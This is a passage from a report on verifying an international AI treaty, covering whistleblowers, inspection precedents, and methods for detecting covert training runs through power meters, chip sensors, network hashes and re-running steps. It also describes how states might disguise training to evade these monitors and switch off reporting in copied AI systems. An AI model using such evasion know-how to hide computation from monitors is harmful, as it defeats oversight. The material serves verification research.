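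Governments may not want to publish such a list, especially if it includes military sites. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees only the declarations that concern their own work. Each employee would read these on a computer while representatives of both sides stood out of view of the screen. An employee who had suspected nothing might then notice a wrong figure. The state could still arrange the work so that each person's part looked correct, or recruit people willing to lie.

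### Whistleblower programmes as a treaty tool

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects because of their information. Wasil and colleagues describe how three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A state that broke an AI treaty would probably not pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

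A reward is useless if the whistleblower cannot safely send a message. Encryption does not help somebody whose computer is compromised or who works under a camera. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building controlled by the treaty's verifiers. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their government could not tell who had reported something. Sending everybody would be impractical, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees. The state might also send the wrong people, although any of them could reveal the deception during the visit.

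This arrangement suits declared laboratories much better than secret ones, because a state that denies having a data centre will not send its staff to talk to inspectors. The visits could still include people on the edge of the project, such as chip engineers, suppliers and former colleagues of researchers who left for unexplained jobs. They might also include specialists the state needs to defeat the treaty's monitoring devices. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. Verifiers could offer each of these researchers a private conversation.

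Scher and Thiergart think states could have human intelligence methods, such as whistleblowers and interviews, working within a year. That is an advantage over monitoring devices that engineers have yet to perfect. Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend whistleblower programmes to complement other methods when a state is actively hiding a cluster.

Paying for information will also attract people who have none. Mulligan warns that AI helps fabricators invent a consistent story and produce documents and pictures to support it. Curveball misled American intelligence about Iraq without such help. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent confirmation, which removes much of the incentive to lie. Every plausible false report would still take up investigators' time, and a cheating state could submit some of its own to keep them busy.

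### Interviews and lie detection

Interviews can catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. If 300 researchers have to explain what they did over the past year, some of their cover stories may contradict each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they inspect. Scher would extend interviews to researchers with the skills to advance frontier AI, a group he estimates at tens of thousands of people worldwide.

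Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room would frighten a witness who wanted to talk. Private interviews would be more useful, but governments would worry that inspectors were using them to steal secrets or recruit spies. Limiting the questions to an agreed list, as Baker and colleagues propose, reduces that worry but makes the answers easier to rehearse.

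Reliable lie detection would change this, but it does not yet exist. The CIA requires polygraph tests for all its staff, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. Mulligan cites an AI system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even with 98 per cent accuracy, if inspectors tested 20,000 researchers, of whom 300 worked on a secret project, they would catch 294 of the 300 but wrongly accuse 394 others.

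Inspectors could still use lie detector results to decide where to look next, so long as nobody treated a failed test as proof. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. For example, a police state could use them to find whistleblowers.

### When AI does the research

The contributor lists are already out of date, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. People are still important, but Scher expects the balance to shift substantially towards AI within a few years. By the time a treaty took effect, AI systems might do most or even all of the research. They are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

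If a secret project needed 30 researchers instead of 300, the chance of a leak in three years would fall from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent, even with Grimes's high value of *p*. The real drop might be larger, because the government could choose the 30 people it trusted most and watch them more closely. But each of the 30 would probably know more about the project, so a single defector could do more damage.

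Automation would do less to shrink the rest of the workforce. Baker and colleagues expect that a project might still need people to lead it and to build and maintain the data centre. Builders and technicians know where the site is, which inspectors need to learn first. They are less likely to know which model is being trained there, so a project with fewer researchers would have fewer people who could reveal it.

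Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train their AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state could remove this behaviour or never add it, but the engineers involved would know. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But inspectors could monitor only the systems they knew about, and a state could copy one of those onto a secret cluster and switch off the copy's reporting.

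## Getting inspectors into a suspected site

Inspectors may learn a suspected site's location from an insider or a satellite, but someone still has to let them in. Most members of the NPT have an agreement that gives the IAEA a general right to inspect their nuclear material, and many have also accepted the Additional Protocol. The model texts of both agreements, reprinted in *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), give inspectors strong rights at declared sites and much weaker ones everywhere else.

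### What the IAEA can demand

Routine inspections cover declared nuclear material. Inspectors may visit only the points in each plant agreed beforehand with the state. They must give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most others, although they can make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Before 1991 Iraq usually refused visas to inspectors without a Soviet or East European passport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. An Iraqi minder stayed with the lone inspector who came, even at lunch and dinner.

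The Additional Protocol adds a right called complementary access. The state has to describe every building on a declared nuclear site, and inspectors can enter any of them with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Their rights are much narrower at a place with no declared nuclear link. The IAEA can name any location in the country, but at first it may only take environmental samples there. It may do more only if the samples don't resolve its question. A state that is "unable" to let inspectors in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for example by letting them take samples at an adjacent location.

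An AI treaty that copied this clause would achieve very little, because chips leave no particles to sample. Inspectors would need a different first step, such as looking inside one hall or measuring the electricity supply. Inspecting from next door might work better for data centres than for centrifuges, since inspectors outside the fence could examine the power lines.

The IAEA's last resort is a special inspection, which it can request even in a state that has not accepted the Protocol. It must first decide that the state's information and explanations are inadequate, then consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply. The board can also report the state to the UN Security Council.

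Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, wrote that the agency had attempted only two special inspections. In 1992 Romania's new government wanted the agency to examine secret plutonium experiments from the Ceausescu era, and the IAEA reported its results within four months. North Korea refused the other inspection.

### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement under the NPT took effect in 1992, and the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. According to Time's *Bomb Brigades*, waste in two buildings at Yongbyon might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, but the country broke earlier promises and barred inspectors from both.

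In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, and American officials showed the agency's board satellite pictures of the buildings it wanted to inspect. North Korea said they were military sites, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor and postponed the inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, who never got the access the IAEA had requested. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

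The refusal made North Korea look guilty to other governments, because an innocent state would have had little reason to risk sanctions over two waste stores. But North Korea kept the evidence from inspectors and gained something to bargain with. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with practitioners, counts the case among the events that led to the Additional Protocol.

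### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a much stronger right. Any member can demand an inspection of any place, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused state must accept it. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can keep the team outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after arrival, but inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site.

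No state has ever requested one of these challenge inspections, although governments have openly accused one another of keeping chemical weapons. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence and would be embarrassed if the building turned out to be empty. The accused could also demand a visit to one of the accuser's own laboratories in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but after almost 30 years without a request, the first would look like a grave accusation.

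An AI treaty could make it less insulting to ask to visit a suspected data centre by giving each side a yearly quota of visits and expecting both to use it, so that visits became routine. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, though only at declared bases.

### Three inspections or seven

Disagreement over the size of such a quota was one of the obstacles to a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet offer of three visits a year and the American demand for seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert.

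A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the instruments leave 50 unexplained tremors a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but even seven visits could miss the test. Whether three are enough depends on how much a government fears being caught and how much it would gain from one secret test, neither of which can be determined from seismology.

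Politicians can also exploit technical doubts. A nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban emphasised assumptions that made hiding a test this way look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects similar disputes over how small a secret training run a treaty must be able to detect, and how quickly. Some objections will expose real weaknesses, and others will come from people who oppose any treaty.

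### What access gives away

The Soviet Union also wanted to keep the number low because inspectors might be spies. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help the other side in a war.

They start with a state that could arm in secret and a rival that has only its own spies and satellites. In each period, secret arming costs the state *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival notices the attempt with probability τ. Success is worth *G* more to the state than what it would get if the deal collapsed, and *S* is the total benefit of keeping the deal, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a deal without inspectors can work only if

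[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, because it forfeits the reward whether it succeeds or gets caught. The right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 10 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20, then τ must be at least 39 per cent. If spies and satellites would notice only 20 per cent of attempts, the deal needs inspectors.

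But the inspectors may learn so much that their own government prefers to abandon the deal and exploit the advantage. A host that foresees this will keep inspectors out. For some pairs of rivals, any access that would reassure one side would be unsafe for the other. AI could make the problem worse, because a model that gave its owner a lasting lead would increase *G*, and the treaty would then need a higher chance of detection.

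Iraq after 1991 is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

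The recordings make this a persuasive explanation of why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little left to hide. But Iraq had also lied for years about real weapons, so Washington's suspicion was partly justified.

Inspectors can sometimes get the answer they need without seeing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. The two sides later agreed on narrower rules. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

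### Managed access to a data centre

According to Daley, a monitor might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the training job involves. The same information would reveal how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, which buildings do national-security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. The host would also have good reason to worry that a visitor might copy a finished model.

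Drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), Daley argues that whether arms control is practical depends partly on how closely the weapon is tied to civilian industry. A missile silo has no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Large AI clusters are easier to recognise than germ laboratories, but the same chips can do both lawful and forbidden work.

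Managed access is the usual compromise. The Additional Protocol lets a state protect commercial and security secrets during a visit, as long as inspectors can get credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests measures such as covering sensitive equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and letting inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random. Most of these would suit a data centre, but logging off the computers would not, because inspectors have come to examine them.

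Inspectors should need less access to a suspected undeclared site than to a declared laboratory, because they first need to establish only whether it contains a large number of AI chips. The owner of an innocent warehouse could let them look into every hall and check the power supply. A building that can receive only 1 megawatt cannot run more than about 770 H100e, and inspectors can establish that limit without seeing a computer screen. If they did find an undeclared cluster, its existence would already be a violation, and they could then start the harder job of finding out what it had trained.

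An intelligence agency's lawful data centre would be harder to inspect. The host could cover screens and labels and let inspectors open a random sample of racks, but it might still refuse to reveal how many chips the agency uses.

Baker is fairly optimistic that states can overcome such worries. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and both allowed inspectors near sensitive equipment. Baker thinks that if engineers develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data on them, the remaining concerns would be no worse than those that states accepted in nuclear treaties. That may be true of revealing locations, but an inspector could steal an AI model more easily than a missile, because a model fits on a few storage drives.

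Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the host could verify what the monitoring system had collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they do not need. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

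### Why better analysis can make agreement harder

Software that can detect a forbidden run in a data centre's records can also extract other secrets from them. Daley's example is that regular summaries of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival with better AI might learn from the same records in ten years.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears such leaks shares less data, so its rival is less sure that the government is complying. The rival's sceptics then demand more access, which makes the government fear leaks more. A more capable monitor can therefore make agreement harder, even though it is better at catching cheats.

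This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and the history of missile treaties is partly evidence against it. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which made it possible to count missiles without entering a base. Better analysis of satellite pictures did not require the host to hand over anything. Daley's loop should be a smaller problem in the search for undeclared data centres than inside declared laboratories, because that search would also start largely from outside.

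### Turning intelligence into evidence

Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the IAEA now evaluates each state as a whole, about once a year, instead of checking each nuclear plant in isolation. Analysts compare the state's reports with inspection results and other information, including news, scientific papers and what governments volunteer about one another. A contradiction gives the agency a reason to question the state and perhaps to request access.

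Krawec looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. The easiest to build would be a public database of research papers, company announcements, patents and hardware shipments, because it would need no government's permission. Krawec rates confidential inventories of data centre hardware as much less feasible, since a central authority would need the power to demand them. But the database would be far more useful for finding a secret cluster if inspectors could check it against the inventories, because a shipment of 10,000 chips is suspicious when no declared data centre has received it.

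Whole-state evaluation is politically sensitive. When the IAEA's board reviewed a report on it in 2013, some members gave what Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, calls a "decidedly vitriolic response". Russia and others feared that the approach gave officials too much discretion and foreign intelligence too much influence.

Inspectors looking for secret sites depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. To persuade other governments, they need evidence that does not rest on the accuser's word. In North Korea, the IAEA's own samples contradicted the official declaration before anyone showed its board satellite pictures. At Fordow, inspectors compared the plant with the layout that Western intelligence officers had described. Independent checks must also be able to clear an accused state, as they did when the IAEA found that the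 papers about uranium from Niger were forged.

A government that shares its evidence may also expose its sources and methods. Coe and Vaynman call this a disclosure dilemma, because the cheating state can then hide better and other states may lose confidence that compliance is worthwhile. Commercial satellite images partly solve this. A government that finds a data centre through a secret source could give inspectors the coordinates and let them buy their own pictures. But if the real evidence is a conversation with an engineer, the pictures may not convince anyone.

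Even good evidence does not force a state to admit inspectors. According to UNIDIR (2020), the IAEA first seeks clarification and then reports its concerns to its board, which decides what to do. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* criticises the board for responding inconsistently to violations by Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Iran has argued that its referral to the Security Council in 2006 had no legal basis, because inspectors had never formally found "non-compliance". An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by defining in advance what counts as a refusal and what happens after one.

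On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The 2006 referral eventually led to sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against referral, and either can veto any Council action. Grossi told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, Al-Monitor reported. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replied in November that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring confused the victim with the aggressor, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

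The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not force either of them to admit AI inspectors. If one refused, the other would have to respond itself, for example by suspending its own compliance or cutting off chip sales.

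## Why finding a data centre does not prove prohibited training

If inspectors enter the suspected building and find it full of computers, they still have to establish four things to show that the state trained a forbidden model there.

| What inspectors must show | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The building holds AI chips | A visit to the halls, or photographs from inside that match the building |
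| The chips are undeclared | Serial numbers missing from the treaty's register, or listed there at another address |
| The chips trained a model | Saved copies of the model, logs of the run, witnesses, or measurements from the time of the run |
| The run broke the limit | Logs that monitors can check, or a count of the chips and how long they ran |

Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers long after a training run has ended, but the run is harder to prove because it leaves no visible mark on the chips.

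### Why chips make worse evidence than uranium

Particles of enriched uranium point to one activity, and they last. The ones at Kalaye Electric survived Iran's renovation of the building.

A chip that spent last month on a prohibited training run looks the same as one that spent it answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. The run leaves only data, such as logs and saved copies of the model. The operators can delete the logs and carry the model away on a few storage drives. Investigators can sometimes recover deleted files, but a state that expected a visit could destroy the drives that held them.

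Nuclear evidence could be ambiguous too. The highly enriched uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric probably came from Pakistan on second-hand parts. Even when analysts knew what a plant did, they could disagree about its purpose. Fordow's centrifuges could have enriched uranium for a reactor or a bomb. American agencies had high confidence that al-Kibar held a reactor but low confidence that it was for weapons. In an AI data centre, inspectors might be unsure not only of the purpose but also of what the chips had been doing.

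### The data centres planned in Yiwu County

Outsiders can struggle to confirm even that a data centre holds the chips its owners describe, as a project in the Gobi Desert shows. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to equip 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai with more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which American rules then barred from China. About 80,500 of these were for a single state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The two chips calculate at about the same speed, so that site would have four-fifths of the reference cluster's computing power and could reach 10²⁶ operations in 36 days.

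The project was public. The companies named the chips in investment documents, tenders and permit filings. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, local governments approved the data centres in the last quarter of 2024, and Bloomberg confirmed a construction site on the edge of Yiwu. Inspectors would have much less evidence about a secret site.

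Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the chips had arrived. People familiar with American investigations had not heard of the projects, and doubted that a smuggling network could supply so many chips. Two senior officials from the Biden administration thought there were about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China. That figure now looks far too low, since the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100e. But Epoch's estimate is for China as a whole, so it does not show whether any chips reached Yiwu.

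The filings show only what the companies hoped to buy. Local officials were offering discounted electricity and other incentives, so applicants may have had a reason to sound ambitious. Satellite pictures of the finished cooling equipment could show roughly how much power the site was built to use, but not which chips were using it. If Epoch's figures for Huawei's chips at Horinger are typical, a Huawei cluster with the same power supply would have about half the computing power. An inspector could identify the chips by opening some of the racks, but no treaty obliges China to allow that. Even a full count of the chips would not show whether they had trained a model.

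### Recognising training as it happens

Monitors have a better chance of telling training from serving users if they can measure a cluster's power use while it is working. When thousands of chips train a large model together, they calculate for part of each cycle and then slow down to exchange results. A cycle takes about a second, and power use falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Chips that serve users handle requests as they come in, so their power use varies less regularly. It also tends to be lower. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training came within about 3 per cent of the equipment's maximum power, while serving users came within about 21 per cent.

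Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for this regular beat with a meter on a data centre's power supply. Their method borrows from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where analysts follow a faint tone as its pitch drifts. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. In tests, 1 per cent of five-minute recordings without a large training run set off a false alarm, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. The researchers therefore also tried a version that combines evidence from many recordings before raising an alarm, and it falsely flagged 3 out of 2,000 simulated data centres in a day.

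Researchers tried eight ways of disguising training from a detector. Only one often defeated it, and in small experiments the most effective version of that disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to train an equally good model. A state using it would need nearly twice the chips or nearly twice the time, either of which would help inspectors.

These results come from simulated data, because companies keep their power records private. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulation of user traffic themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. The method also works by detecting a regular cycle, and some other programs and small training runs that the treaty allows have similar cycles.

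A sensor close to the chip gives more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current millions of times a second. They compared training and serving for 17 language models, along with 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Training stood out most when the chip updated the model's internal numbers, a step that briefly lowered the current and that serving users doesn't involve. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Inspectors would need physical access to the servers, and Gargiulo and Kulp think continuous on-site monitoring would probably be necessary.

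In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for hidden training in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including processor and memory activity, power draw and temperature. None of the readings reveals the model or its data, which should make them easier for a host to accept. But the host could falsify them, because its own software reports them. The results therefore hold only if engineers build chips and software that prevent this.

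Both of these chip-level methods learn from labelled examples of training, so they may miss training that a cheat disguises in a way the examples do not cover. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that instead records the current while a chip does the work its owner has declared, then looks for anything that does not match. Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training among normal work on one chip, and the monitor detected them all, typically within three seconds.

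Such an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson's monitor also reacted to ordinary scientific calculations, and to a test in which the chip performed training calculations but discarded every update, so no model improved. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which is not a finding that the state has cheated.

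The monitor also depends on the original recording being complete and uncorrupted. If the recording omits some lawful work, inspectors will notice because the alarm will go off almost constantly. But if the owner corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss training without showing any fault. Inspectors who verify nuclear warheads by comparing them with a sample have a similar problem, because they must first know that the sample is genuine.

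| Method | What the host must allow | Tested on | Result without disguise | Detection under the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter for the whole site | A secure meter on the power supply | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of runs within a day |
| Current probe at the chip | Sensors in the servers | One chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
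| The chip's own readings | Hardware that prevents false readings | One to eight chips | 98% accuracy | 43–87% |
| Comparison with declared work | Sensors and supervised recordings | One chip | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% |

The last row looks best, but Kimpson did not test the disguise that the two methods above it handled worst. The model was also tiny, with 168 million internal numbers. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, the reference cluster would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reasonably ignore isolated alarms, since a large run uses thousands of chips at once, but nobody has tested this on a real cluster.

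In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a hostile state's work from measurements such as power use. The 2026 results are more encouraging, especially because most of the disguises required a lot of resources. However, the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a government could spend far more on devising them.

The distinction between training and serving users may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, and that models increasingly gain ability from extra computation after training. Reinforcement learning already makes them harder to distinguish, because the model spends much of the process producing answers, as it does when serving users.

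All of these methods measure chips while they are running, and a secret data centre would have no sensors installed before it was found. The training run might be over by the time inspectors arrived. Old electricity records would be little help, since utilities typically record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, averaging the power over even one second reduced detection to about a third.

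### Network traffic and chip memory

The data that chips exchange would be better evidence than their power use. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the cables between chips, which could show whether a cluster had run only the declared work. The host would worry that the taps could be used to steal its model or its users' messages.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, suggests a way round this. Each tap would turn the traffic into short codes called hashes, which reveal nothing about the data but would change if anybody altered it. Monitors would receive only the hashes. They would later choose some at random, and the host would have to put the matching data into a sealed computer system that reported only whether the work was allowed.

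The draft proposes building this from existing parts, but nobody has yet shown that it can withstand attack by a hostile state. Hardware faults and software bugs could also produce a mismatch that looked like cheating. The draft therefore recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate each mismatch and attribute it to error or malice, and it cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning. Such a procedure would be valuable, but some faults may never be clearly explained.

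Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each chip that would save snapshots of the chip's memory, so that monitors could compare the contents with the declared work. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They also suggest making large training runs impractical in data centres meant only to serve users, by letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest. A user's question and its answer are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but training requires far more traffic. Limiting connections in this way would require physical access and continued monitoring, but the host would not have to reveal its code.

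### Re-running parts of a declared run

Monitors can also check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Repeating all of it would be expensive, and the result would be inconclusive because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random numbers produce different models, both valid. But if monitors start from a saved copy of the model and use the same data in the same order, repeating a few steps should give the same result apart from small rounding differences.

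Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system of this kind to check scientific claims about AI models. It records a compact fingerprint of the model at every step and repeats a random sample of the steps. Suppose it repeats each step with probability *p*, and a developer has falsified *k* steps. In the simplest case, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the system repeats 1 per cent of the training steps and the developer has falsified 500, the chance that it repeats none of the falsified steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with up to 2 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models, and found that it slowed training by at most 19 per cent.

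Re-running the work demands more cooperation than any of the sensors, because the host has to keep its code, data and saved models available for checking. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also see an unsolved problem in detecting code and data that a cheat has designed to pass such checks.

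A successful check shows that the declared run took place, but the same chips may also have done other work, so monitors have to account for the rest of their time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that in data centres that are allowed only to serve users, monitors would have to do at least one of three things: account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity could carry hidden data. It reports no known prototype that meets any of these standards.

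### Counting the operations

Even if inspectors prove that a cluster trained a model, they still have to show that the run exceeded the limit. Electricity seems a natural measure, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a cluster's energy use as

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead,

where the overhead covers things like cooling and idle chips. A meter gives only the total. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25, mostly because of the number format, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of work.

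The researchers calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter might fail to rule out at a site that also did declared work. In the worst case, it was 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format, a figure that can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but the researchers also constructed an example that hid at least 41 per cent. With several additional restrictions, including the right to re-run the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

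That is a big improvement, but a large site could still hide a training run. The reference cluster has a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. If monitors could not account for 5.9 per cent of that, a hidden run could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days.

A count of the chips can be more useful, particularly for clearing a suspect. Suppose inspectors find 10,000 H100e in a building that had no power supply until 90 days earlier. At the realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, the cluster could have performed at most

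10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is less than a third of the limit. If the building had been running for two years, the same calculation would show that the cluster could have broken the limit, but not that it did.

### A rule against undeclared clusters

A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring states to declare every AI cluster above a certain size and treating any undeclared one as a violation, whatever its use. Inspectors would then only need to count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register.

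Nuclear safeguards work in a similar way. The IAEA's board could find that Iran had reported Fordow too late without proving that Iran wanted a bomb, and Syria's violation was its failure to declare a reactor. Under such a rule, an AI violation would begin when the state installed the chips, so inspectors could act before the training was finished. The evidence would also be hardware, which is much harder to destroy than files. The reference cluster would fill about 12,500 eight-chip servers, and when Iraq tried to truck its calutron magnets away, inspectors photographed the trucks. The treaty could also treat a refusal to let inspectors in as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

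For secret sites, the only practical rule is probably to treat failure to report a cluster as a violation in itself. Finding an unreported cluster would establish that violation, but other governments would still have to decide how to respond. They would want to know what the chips had done, because a company that had made a mistake in its paperwork, an intelligence agency breaking codes and a laboratory training a forbidden model call for very different responses. If a forbidden model existed, they would also have to find the copies, since confiscating the chips would not remove them.

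The rule would not help with forbidden training inside a declared data centre. By making secret sites riskier, it might encourage a state to cheat at declared ones, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. Monitors there would have to rely on sensors, network taps and re-running computations, but they could install the equipment before a suspicious run began.

Governments would probably also demand exemptions, such as for weather centres or military computers. If an exemption depended on use, inspectors would again have to tell one kind of work from another. Rahman and Tajdari ran scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining on the same kinds of chips that trained their models. A safer rule would let a sensitive site keep its work private but make the state declare how many chips the site had, if the state's intelligence agencies would accept that.

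States would also argue about the size limit, because no neutral method exists for converting every chip into H100-equivalents. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower version of the H100, to comply with earlier American limits on exports to China. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the H100 is 3.3 times as fast as the H20 in one number format used for AI and 6.7 times as fast in another. A cluster of 10,000 H20s would therefore count as about 3,000 H100-equivalents or about 1,500. If the treaty set the limit at 2,000, the choice of format would determine whether the cluster was legal.

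A state could also keep each of its clusters just below the limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that it might combine several sites with around 5,000 chips each for one large training run, so monitors may have to cover even fairly small data centres. But a lower limit would also apply to more universities and ordinary companies, some of which would forget to register.

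## One large site or many small ones

Splitting a large training run between distant sites used to be too slow to be practical. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Newer training methods have removed most of the delay, so a state could now hide many small clusters instead of one large one.

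### How distant sites train one model

In low-communication training, each site has its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data. It trains alone for perhaps 100 steps, then sends out the changes to its copy. The sites average these changes, update the shared model and start again. In 2023 tests of one such method, DiLoCo, sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. Later versions also compress the changes and send them while the chips continue training.

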